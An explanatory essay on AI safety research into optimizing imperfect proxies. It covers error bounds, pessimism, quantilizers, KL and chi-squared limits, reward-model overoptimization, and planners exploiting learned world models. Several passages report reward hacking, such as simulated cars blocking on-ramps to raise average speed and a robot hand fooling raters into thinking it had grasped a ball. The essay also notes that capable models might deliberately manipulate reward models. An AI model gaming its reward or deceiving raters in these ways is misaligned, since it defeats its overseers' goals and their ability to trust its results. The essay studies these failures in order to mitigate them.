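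Dyer and colleagues suggest that an expert might supply a trustworthy upper limit on s + e, but they think this is unreasonable to expect when the models are black boxes, as an AI's model of the world may well be. Finding the value by experiment takes a lot of work because both errors are maxima over all actions, and someone who had tried every action in the detailed model would already know which one was best.

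Zennaro and colleagues tested what happens when the errors grow. Their agent started with reward estimates carried over from the detailed model and dropped any action whose range of plausible rewards lay entirely below another's. It learned faster than an agent starting from scratch when the rewards were 0, 1 and 2. It did worse when they were 0.4, 0.5 and 10, which raised the errors.

### A separate limit for each action

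A single ε is as large as the worst error anywhere, even if the worst error belongs to an action that no sensible agent would take. Suppose instead that each action has its own limit u(a), so that P(a) and U(a) differ by at most u(a), and that the agent maximizes P(a) − u(a), the lowest true value the action could have. Call its choice ã. Then:

U(ã) ≥ P(ã) − u(ã) ≥ P(a*) − u(a*) ≥ U(a*) − 2u(a*)

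The first step holds because u bounds the error at ã, the second because ã has the highest lower bound, and the third because u bounds the error at a*. As long as the bounds are valid, the loss is at most twice the bound at the best action, however large the errors are elsewhere.

In the room with ten vents, ε was 100 and the guarantee was empty. If u is instead 3 for rooms in which no cell is more than a degree from the mean, and 100 for all others, the even room has a lower limit of 97 and no uneven room has one above 0. The agent therefore heats the room evenly and loses at most 6 points. A valid error limit can also give a useful guarantee when the value jumps, because it can be small for forecasts in the middle of the range and 60 near the edges.

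For actions other than a*, it is enough to limit how much P overvalues them, so P may undervalue them by any amount. The proof also works with any action b in place of a*, so the agent's loss compared with b is at most 2u(b). If people don't understand the best action at all, the agent still does nearly as well as the best action they do understand.

This idea is known as pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of past data without experimenting. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give patients and students as examples of people whom experiments could harm. They explain pessimism with a choice among several arms, some of which have little data. An agent that picks the arm with the highest estimate may choose a bad one whose few samples happened to be lucky, so its guarantee depends on the most uncertain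 estimate among all the arms. If the agent instead picks the arm with the highest lower limit, its guarantee depends only on the uncertainty about the best arm. Agents that can experiment raise uncertain estimates instead, which leads them to try those arms and learn more, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

Pessimism reduces the data requirement most when plans are long. Without it, the data have to cover every policy the agent might choose, whereas a pessimistic agent only needs data that cover one good policy. Jiang and Xie's example is a tree where every sequence of choices leads somewhere different. With two choices at each of 30 steps there are over a billion routes, so in any dataset some routes must be at least a billion times rarer than under a policy that follows them.

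Choosing the policy with the highest lower limit can lose less than 2u(a*), where u(a*) is the error bound for the best policy. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (2022) proves that the loss is at most the best policy's true value minus its lower limit. This difference is u(a*) if the policy's score is exactly right, and 2u(a*) only if the score is as low as the error bound allows. For plans with many steps, *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) bounds the loss by the discounted sum of twice the error bound at each step along the best policy's path, so uncertainty off that path doesn't add to the bound.

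Pessimism makes the agent miss opportunities. The room with the warm chair has a true value of 100, but its score is 40 and its limit is 100, so the agent would reject it even if the heater were too weak to warm the whole room.

### Honest limits for unfamiliar actions

An agent most needs a trustworthy u(a) for actions that nobody has tried, but there is no data on those actions. A formally valid limit for them is still easy to find. In a worked case in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), the penalty for an untried action is at least as large as the greatest value any action could have. That works because rewards there lie in a known range. Where nobody knows how bad an outcome could be, u can be infinite for any unfamiliar action, and the proof still holds.

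An agent with infinite error limits for unfamiliar actions never takes them. That may be a good way to run a heating system, but it gives up the main benefit of an AI with a better model than ours, which is finding plans nobody has thought of. For those plans, u has to be small and still be a true upper bound on the error, and pessimism doesn't provide a way to find such a u.

It is also unclear what counts as familiar. People have set rooms to 21 °C millions of times, nearly always with heaters that warm the air fairly evenly. If u depends on how often people have carried out the high-level action, the cold-corner room gets a small limit based on experience with evenly heated rooms. If u depends on the exact temperatures of all ten cells, almost every room is new. A measure between these two needs a rule for which low-level differences matter, and that rule is itself an abstraction that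 can fail in the same way as τ.

An error bound estimated from the wrong kind of data is too small. Data about translated value can bound the gap between P and T, and with enough data that bound becomes tight. But no amount of this data would reveal that T overrates the room at 1 °C, because τ always records 21 °C there. Bounding the whole error requires judgements from people who have seen the outcomes in detail or lived in them.

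Some error bounds can't be computed directly, even with good data. Jiang and Xie note that the error for a many-step policy depends on how often the policy would visit states that are rare in the data, which is generally unknown because it depends on how the world works. They therefore keep every value function that is consistent with the data and score each policy by the lowest value that any of them gives it. This score is a true lower bound on the policy's value if the correct value function is among the candidates, which is the same kind of assumption that a Bayesian correction needs. To apply this method to human values, an agent would have to keep every interpretation of what people want that fits their judgements so far, and the correct interpretation would have to be among them.

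For random noise, the penalty grows slowly as the number of actions increases. If each action's error limit held with a probability of 95%, about 50,000 out of a million would fail, and a search could find those. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* lets each of A limits fail with a probability of at most ξ/A, so that all of them hold together with a probability of at least 1 − ξ. The penalty then includes a factor of √(2 ln(2A/ξ)). When ξ is 5%, that factor rises from about 3.5 for ten actions to 5.9 for a million. But the calculation relies on errors averaging out over repeated trials, and the error in τ doesn't average out because it is the same on every trial.

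If a few limits are too small, the problem returns, because an agent searching for a high P − u favours actions whose error exceeds their limit. The ten bad plans had P = 100, so limits of 200 give them all a P − u of −100, far below the ordinary plans. But if one of them has a limit of 50 instead, its P − u is 50. No ordinary plan's P − u can exceed 1, so a full search picks the bad plan.

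## What an average-case bound guarantees when the search is limited

The average error across the million plans was only 0.002. Even without a useful worst-case bound, an average that small can protect people if the distribution of the agent's choices stays close enough to the one used to measure the error.

Let D be this reference distribution, and let ε now stand for the average size of the error, |P(a) − U(a)|, when D draws the action. The agent draws its own action from a distribution π, which may put all its probability on one action. If no action is more than k times as likely under π as under D, then:

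Σ π(a) · |P(a) − U(a)| ≤ Σ k · D(a) · |P(a) − U(a)| = kε

The agent's expected error is therefore at most kε, and its expected true value is at least its expected score minus kε. Here k measures optimization pressure and equals 1 for an agent that copies the reference exactly. If the agent takes an action that never occurs under the reference, no finite k exists and the bound guarantees nothing.

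The proof also works for pairs of a context and an action, so it covers an agent that observes something before it acts. In the empty safe example, random dialing gives an average error of 0.01. An agent that sees the combination always dials the right number, so matching pairs of combination and number are 100 times as likely as under random dialing. The bound is then 100 × 0.01 = 1, which is exactly the agent's error.

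The same reasoning extends the implementation-averaged distance to agents that control the low-level details. The average gap for the fan heater was 0.001. If an agent with ten vents never uses any arrangement of the cells more than 20 times as often as the heater would, its average gap is at most 20 × 0.001 = 0.02.

Since kε limits the expected error, the chance of an error of size x or more is at most kε/x.

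### Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers

An agent that draws n actions from D and takes the one with the highest P can only choose an action it has drawn. The chance of drawing a given action a in n draws is at most n · D(a), so k is at most n and the expected error is at most nε. For the million plans, with 10,000 draws, the chosen plan's expected score exceeded its expected true value by 19.0, close to the bound of 20.

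When a person approves the best of fifty plans, k is also at most 50, provided that the AI drew the plans from the reference. If the AI searched for each plan separately, all fifty may already be plans that people would never have proposed.

Jessica Taylor's 2015 quantilizer limits k more directly. It ranks actions by score, then samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their probabilities under D. Each of these actions becomes 1/q times as likely as it was under D, so k = 1/q. The table applies this to the million plans.

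| Top fraction q | k | Bound kε | Expected P | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.002 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.2 | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2 | 1.99 | −0.01 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 200 | 100 | −100 |

The expected error equals the bound in every row because all the error is in the ten highest-scoring plans, which are the top 0.001%.

The agent can't observe U, but if it knows that ε is 0.002, it can subtract kε from its expected score for each q and choose the q with the highest result. Here that is about the top 4.5%, which gives an expected true value of 0.955. Random draws achieved at most about 0.94, regardless of how many the agent took.

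Ryan Carey's post *When to use quantilization* explains that a quantilizer has the highest expected score among all choices with the same limit on k, because it gives the top-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows until none is left. The three-step argument for worst-case bounds then shows that a quantilizer loses at most 2kε of true value compared with any other choice that respects the limit.

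In a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a reader says that taking the best of N samples is simpler than quantilizing and almost as good. The best of 100 plans ranks around the top 1% on average, while a quantilizer with k = 100 averages around the top 0.5%.

Taylor's own theorem bounds harm instead of error. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, picking from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much expected harm as following the reference, and picking from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. The bound applies to any kind of harm, including kinds that P omits, so people don't need to know how accurate P is as long as they know that the reference rarely does damage.

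A similar result holds when an agent's reward signal is wrong in a few states. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. If one of 1,000 states is corrupt and 100 states exceed the threshold, the agent has at most a 1% chance of settling in the corrupt one.

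The average must not let positive and negative errors cancel. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the guarantee for errors that can cancel. If the signed errors average at most ε and no action is undervalued by more than c, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus:

ε/q + (1/q − 1) · c

In the room with the warm chair, τ undervalued the outcome by 60 points. With c = 60 and q = 1%, the second term alone is 5,940 points on a 100-point scale. If neither undervaluation nor overvaluation has a limit, only exact copying of the reference has a guarantee. Counting only overvaluation, or the absolute size of errors, avoids this problem.

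Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of human play as the reference. In one, a car had to get out of a valley, but its score rewarded being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which players could earn endless points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Agents trained to maximize the score did badly on all three by the designer's measure, and the quantilizers beat them.

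Quantilizing did less well against plain imitation of all the recordings. It was clearly better only in the hopping task, using the top 1% of recordings, and was somewhat worse in the other two. The theory gave most reason to expect success in the pinball task, the only one of the three where the score could never undervalue a way of playing. Carey's quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the best recordings, so they only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

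### Limits on KL divergence

Developers rarely cap k when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training a chatbot on people's ratings, the reference is the model as it was before this training. The objective is the score minus a penalty for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from that reference:

KL = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / D(a) )

Limiting k also limits KL, which is at most ln k, but a small KL still allows a very large k. If an agent takes one of the ten bad plans 1% of the time and otherwise draws from the reference, the bad plans become a thousand times as likely as before, yet the KL is only 0.06. The agent's expected score rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and its expected true value falls from 0.5 to −0.5. An agent that maximized P subject to a KL of 0.06 would choose almost exactly this mixture. Even taking the better of two random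 plans has a larger KL, 0.19.

The protection a KL limit gives depends on how common large errors are under the reference distribution. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the limit can't raise the average error by more than σ√(2 · KL). Picking the best of a million draws has a KL of about 12.8, so the bound is 5.1σ. This is close to the 4.9σ by which the highest of a million unbiased estimates exceeds the truth on average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result for light-tailed distributions, that the change in the average shrinks to zero as the KL does.

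They also prove that this protection disappears for heavy tails, where the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as its size grows. For any target, however high, and any KL limit, however strict, some distribution within the limit has an average above the target. One way to construct it is to raise the chance of exceeding a high threshold t to c/t. This adds at least c to the average whatever t is, but requires less KL as t grows. For example, if the chance of an error above x is x^−2.5 and c is 10, the KL is 0.12 when t is 1,000, 0.015 when t is 10,000, and 0.0002 when t is a million.

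Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models trained with RLHF. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, the expected score can grow without limit while true value ends up no higher than the reference's. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, loosening the penalty raises true value without limit, as long as true value has no ceiling. They doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice.

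They then examined two of the reward models that supply the score in RLHF. The scores of 16,000 generated texts and 30,000 random strings looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would rate extremely highly. The best text they found scored about 1.9 above the average, but producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35, because it was so improbable, and would raise the average score by only 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the tails of the score are only indirect evidence about the tails of the error.

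According to Kwa and colleagues, a bounded score also prevents the problem. It does so by limiting k. An agent that maximizes its expected score minus β · KL chooses each action with probability proportional to D(a) · exp(P(a)/β). If all scores lie within B points of each other, no action can become more than exp(B/β) times as likely as under D. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, k is at most 7.4, and the expected error is at most 7.4ε. But the limit on k grows very fast as developers weaken the penalty, reaching about 485 million at β = 0.05.

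### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared limit

Chi-squared divergence penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily:

χ² = Σ π(a)² / D(a) − 1

The mixture with a KL of 0.06 has a χ² of about 10. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has a χ² of 9, so by this measure the mixture departs further from the reference.

The limit that gives the best guarantee depends on what people know about the errors. The table compares bounds on the expected error of an agent that picks from the top 1%, for normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 and for the million plans.

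| What people know about the errors | Measure of departure | Bound, normal errors | Bound, million plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size | k = 100 | 80 | 0.2 |
| Average and standard deviation | χ² = 99 | 9.9 | 6.3 |
| Normal, with known standard deviation | KL = 4.6 | 3.0 | does not apply |
| Everything | the exact worst case for k = 100 | 2.7 | 0.2 |

With well-behaved errors, kε is far too pessimistic. With rare, huge errors it is exact, and the standard deviation gives a much weaker result.

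Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the χ² limit when people know only that P and U have a correlation of r under a reference policy. In standard deviations, P can be split into r times U and a remainder that is uncorrelated with U. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), so moving away from the reference can raise its average by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). This gives:

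gain in U ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in P − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead compute the worst true value function that has the given correlation with P, and train the agent against it. Their guarantee is:

gain in U ≥ r · (gain in P) − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − (gain in P)² )

For example, suppose r is 0.9 and the scores are normally distributed under the reference.

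| Agent picks from | Gain in P | χ² | Guaranteed gain in U, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed gain in U, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 99 | −1.86 | −1.78 |

So even a correlation of 0.9 doesn't justify picking from the top 1%. Among the million plans, P is exactly right for all but ten, but the correlation is −0.09, so Laidlaw and colleagues wouldn't count P as a proxy there.

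They tested the limits in five simulated environments where the score was a flawed stand-in for the designer's goal. In the traffic simulation, self-driving cars were meant to reduce commuting times but were scored on average speed. With no limit, they blocked the on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway could move faster. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

| Environment | Reference policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
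|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Every optimizer without a limit did much worse than the reference, while the χ² limit beat the reference everywhere. In the pandemic simulation, though, the χ² limit recovered only about a tenth of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward. These results also use the penalty strength that worked best according to the true reward, so someone with only a proxy couldn't have chosen it the same way.

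Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than this method in five environments, and steadier performance as the correlation between score and true reward varies. Relative to the score, their penalty is 1/r times as strong as this method's, so their method is more cautious when the correlation is weak. It still needs a value for r, and its guarantee holds only if the true reward has that correlation with the score.

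### Stopping a search early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why true value often rises at first and falls later. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, and these points fill a solid shape with flat faces. The expected score and the true value each rise fastest in a fixed direction, and the angle between these directions is θ.

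The geometry is like that of someone trying to walk north through a fenced field with a compass that points 40° east of north. At first every step takes them further north. Then they reach a fence that runs almost due east but slopes slightly south. Each metre they walk east along the fence still takes them half a metre in the compass's direction, but it also takes them 0.17 metres south.

The remedy is to stop when the gain in score per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. For θ = 40° the threshold is 0.64, so the walker stops at the fence. This rule prevents true value from falling for any goal within θ of the score's direction. (The paper's pseudocode has the comparison the wrong way round, but its corollary states it correctly.)

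Karwowski and colleagues varied the score, the true reward and the optimization pressure in small simulated worlds such as grids and trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the world's type and size. The walker example shows how stopping can lose reward. If people know only that the compass is off by at most 40°, the goal might lie 80° east of north, in which case each further metre along the fence would have brought the walker 0.94 metres closer.

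The rule needs an upper limit on θ, and if that limit is too low, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. The angle also gives states that people rarely visit as much weight as common ones. Laidlaw and colleagues instead use a correlation that weights states by how often the reference policy visits them. This correlation is easier to estimate from ordinary behaviour, but it is less informative about unusual states.

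### What the limits cost and where they fail

A limit on k restricts rare good actions as much as rare bad ones. Suppose a cure for a disease appears among people's plans one time in a billion. A quantilizer that picks from the top thousandth of plans chooses it at most one time in a million. To choose it every time, the agent would need a k of a billion, and with an ε of 0.002 the bound on its error would be two million points. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues more generally that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model that supplies its reference to the extent that it is more powerful. It adds that quantilizing takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. Finding one plan from the top fraction q takes about 1/q draws.

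The choice of reference matters just as much. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them, but an agent would have to learn those probabilities from examples. If the learned model makes a harmful action m times as likely as it is among real people, the limit on that action relative to real people becomes mk. For an action that people take one time in a billion and the model takes one time in a million, m is 1,000.

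The reference already includes some disasters. If ordinary human decisions cause one every million times, an agent that picks from the top 1% may cause one every 10,000 times. Over 1,000 decisions, it would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one. Taylor also shows that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Suppose half of people's actions gain 50 points and half lose 50. The reference breaks even, but its average harm, counting only losses, is 25 points. A limit of ten times that amount, or 250 points, excludes nothing because no action loses more than 50.

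Small departures from the reference can add up to a large one over many choices. Suppose that every hour the reference turns a thermostat up or down by one degree with equal probability, starting at 21 °C. An agent that may at most double the probability of any choice can turn it down every hour. After 22 hours the room is at −1 °C. The reference would reach that temperature in 22 hours with a probability of only 1 in 2²², or about 1 in 4.2 million, so a limit of 2 on each choice allows a factor of 2²² over the whole sequence.

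In the blood glucose simulation, a policy that was only slightly more likely than the reference to give a little less insulin led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no limit on the probabilities of individual actions can guarantee an improvement in true reward, so they limit how often the agent reaches each state. In the thermostat example, such a limit would penalize the agent for reaching −1 °C, even if each step was ordinary.

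Limiting k for the whole plan also works, but it leaves the agent little freedom at each step of a long plan. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to plans with many steps and shows that computing the best policy isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. However, it assumes that the harm from each decision is independent of the others. This fails for the thermostat, because one cold hour is harmless but 22 in a row burst the pipe.

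The agent can also make the reference obsolete. Suppose people measured ε in a house with fan heaters, and the agent then replaces the heaters with ten vents that blow unevenly. People still set the thermostat to 21 °C, and an agent that copies this habit exactly still has a k of 1. But the same setting now produces a cold corner, so the old ε no longer applies. Somebody has to prevent the agent from making such changes or measure ε again after each one.

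## Experiments in which optimizers exploit imperfect models

The million plans and the ten-cell room are invented examples. Experiments can show how often real optimizers end up at the errors of real models, and how much they lose when they do. The most direct evidence comes from planners that search inside a learned model of the world.

### Planning with learned world models

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long known that an agent can exploit a learned model. Two 2020 methods, MOPO and MOReL, train an agent inside a model learned from fixed data and apply the pessimism described earlier by penalizing the agent for entering regions where the model is uncertain.

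Newer agents often plan with latent world models. Such a model has an encoder, which turns a camera image into a list of numbers, and a predictor, which forecasts how those numbers change when the agent acts. The planner searches for actions whose predicted final encoding is close to that of a goal image.

This set-up resembles a human-AI abstraction, though the coarse model belongs to the machine. The encoder plays the role of τ, the predictor that of M_H, and the simulator in which the agent moves that of M_L. P corresponds to the planner's forecast of the distance to the goal, where smaller is better. T is the distance to the goal measured from the encoding of the image that the simulator actually reaches. U corresponds to whether the agent has really solved the task.

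Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured all three as a planner searched for longer. Their main planner uses the cross-entropy method. It samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best forecasts, samples 300 more that resemble those, and repeats this for 30 iterations. In one task, called Wall, an agent has to pass through a door into another room. They carried out the planner's current plan after every iteration on 148 problems. The success rate fell from 56% after 11 iterations to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the forecasts kept improving. At iteration 30, the current plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

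They also ran 50 of the planner's candidates at two stages of the search. At iteration 10, 85% of the difference in forecast cost between two candidates carried over to their real costs. At iteration 20 only 44% did, so by then the planner was selecting candidates mostly on forecast error.

Tian and colleagues traced the error on Wall to the training data, where the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates, so its predicted position changes by only half as much as the agent moves. Its average error on validation data looked normal, presumably because those data contain the same mistake. The planner exploited the error by choosing actions that were too large. When the researchers retrained the model on corrected positions, success rose to 82%, and the planner lost only 5% of the problems it had solved. Unlike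 the rare errors among the million plans, this error was common, and the validation data couldn't reveal it.

The table gives the share of problems solved by the final plan, without replanning. In Cube, a robot arm has to move a cube, and TwoRoom is another navigation task.

| Planner | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Actions limited to the range in the training data | 52% | 61% | 70% |
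| No penalty, stopped at the best iteration | 56% | 68% | 80% |
| Penalty for disagreement among five models | 61% | not reported | not reported |
| Round-trip penalty | 76% | 79% | 81% |

The penalty for disagreement follows the idea behind MOPO and MOReL. It helped, but models trained on the same faulty positions may all make the same wrong forecast, leaving no disagreement to penalize. The round-trip penalty uses a small extra network that takes two successive forecast states and estimates the total action needed to get from one to the other. If the plan's actions add up to something else, the planner lowers the plan's score.

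Penalties can lower success when a planner exploits its model little. Tian and colleagues ran plans in a simulator to check whether problems solved in the model were really solved. In six of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner they tested, at most 8% of the solved problems failed this check, and in two of those none did. The round-trip penalty lowered success in five of these six, in one case from 67% to 52%. In the other seven combinations, between 14% and 68% failed, and the penalty always raised success, although two of the gains were too small to be statistically significant. Developers therefore need to know whether a planner exploits its model before they add a penalty.

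The forecast cost and several measures of how unusual the model's forecast looked barely distinguished failing plans from successful ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.56 on Wall or 0.63 on Cube. Nearly every failing plan had a forecast that ended as close to the training data as real images do. An error limit u(a) based on how familiar the forecast looks would therefore have been small for nearly all the plans that failed.

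The results also show that optimization pressure is hard to measure by counting candidates. Tripling the candidates per iteration changed success on Wall from 39% to 45%, not a significant difference, whereas doubling the iterations lowered it to 28%. Each iteration samples around the best candidates from the last one, so the limit for best-of-n sampling doesn't apply, and after 9,000 candidates a plan can be far more than 9,000 times as likely as it was at the start.

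Feedback from the environment limited the damage. The standard procedure on Wall stops each search after 10 iterations and lets the agent plan again from wherever it ended up. With a second plan, the agent solved 88% of the problems without a penalty and 89% with one. Replanning works here because an agent on the wrong side of a wall can try again, but it can't undo damage such as burst pipes.

In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) ran a smaller test on a block-pushing task, varying only the number of planning updates at a single decision. With 4, 8 and 12 updates, the agent succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases. All the changes came from one of the eight scenes, so this is weak evidence on its own. In that scene, though, with each of the two world models Chen tried, the searches that led to failure had picked plans with better predicted outcomes than the searches that led to success.

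*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) describes the same risk, that the optimizer concentrates on action sequences for which the learned model's error happens to be favourable. Another remedy is to change the model instead of the planner. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) searches for the small changes to a state or action that most increase the model's prediction error, and trains the model on those cases. This makes planning more stable. The error it reduces is closer to the worst case than the error ordinary training reduces, but it does so only near the examples in the data.

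### Optimizing a learned reward

A reward model scores a chatbot's answer without having to forecast anything, and its score differs from the one people would have given. The difference is a translation error, T − U, if people's judgement counts as the true value.

Human judgements are expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, put a machine in the place of people. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, defined the true value. It compared pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons. They then optimized a language model against the small reward models and recorded the gold score. They measured optimization pressure as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. The gold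 score, starting from zero, followed these curves:

- best-of-n sampling: d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For example, if the best result came from picking among about 150 answers (a KL of 4), the gain would vanish at a KL of 16, which requires picking among about 24 million. The curve for reinforcement learning falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak.

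Gao and colleagues fitted these formulas to data and did not derive them. However, they proposed the first after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit the results at 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so true value fell later and more slowly. More training data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. A language model with 6 billion parameters, optimized against the same reward model, overshot by about as much as one with 1.2 billion, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

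Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning didn't raise the gold score at any given KL and only made training converge earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach a similar score, so the same KL limit permits different amounts of over-optimization depending on the method.

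Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the decline, because true value would then keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the reward model's errors on answers unlike those it was trained on. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed scores in the two reward models they examined. Errors that are larger for worse answers therefore seem a likelier cause than heavy tails, although the two papers studied different reward models.

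True value does not always decline smoothly. According to Gao and colleagues, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found phase transitions in some of the varied reinforcement learning environments they tested. At these thresholds, a slightly more capable agent behaves quite differently and its true reward drops sharply. A curve fitted below the threshold would not predict the drop. Gao and colleagues also warn that their own curves may no longer hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model on purpose.

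Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on people's comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the over-optimization curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true value. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

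Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their theory, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whatever the method, the average gain in true reward is at most:

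σ · √( 2 · min{ KL, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

If pM is 1,000, the largest gain the data can support is 3.9σ, and raising the KL above 7.6 can't increase that limit. Doubling the limit would take a pM of about 8 trillion. To test how the gain depends on data, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers. This peak grew roughly as the square root of ln M. For the smallest reward model, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M. A formula using ln M fit almost as well, explaining 99.0%. The pattern also held when noise had changed a third of the comparisons.

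The theory describes a mild case. It assumes that all rewards are independent and normally distributed, so picking the wrong answer wastes an opportunity but never causes a disaster. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a language model by reinforcement learning.

A gold model also leaves out the errors in people's judgement. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human ratings to appear to grasp a ball. The raters thought it had grasped the ball, so an experiment that treated their ratings as the truth would have recorded no error.

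### Abstractions found inside neural networks

Interpretability researchers use explicit causal abstractions, in which τ maps a network's internal states to the variables of a simple algorithm. They measure the fit by interchange intervention accuracy, the swap test described earlier. Early methods searched for τ by brute force. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a suitable rotation of the network's internal states, and reported an accuracy of 100%. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the approach to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model.

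A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require τ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction the definition excludes almost nothing. If a network gives the right answers on a task, any algorithm for that task is an abstraction of the network for swaps of this kind. The main conditions are that every layer keeps all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some state that leads to it.

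Roughly, a hidden state that retains everything about the input identifies the input, so a flexible enough map can look up the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. After a swap, the map can convert the result into whichever hidden state makes the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, almost regardless of how the network solves the task.

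Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a language model reads a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and must name the other person. They tested language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learned the task, yet flexible maps aligned them with the algorithm too. Flexible maps also reached 100% accuracy on networks with random weights, at every size. Linear maps came close to 100% only once the largest network was fully trained. On a simpler task with a small network, flexible maps exceeded 80% on random weights, but accuracy for one of the three algorithms stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small to exploit what the network had stored, so the theorem doesn't mean that people will find every alignment.

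Goodhart's law therefore also applies to the search for the abstraction. Someone who picks τ for its high agreement score is optimizing a proxy for understanding the network, and searching a more flexible family of maps increases the optimization pressure on that proxy. If people used such a τ to read an AI's plans in their own terms, a perfect agreement score wouldn't show that the AI has the concept "comfortable room".

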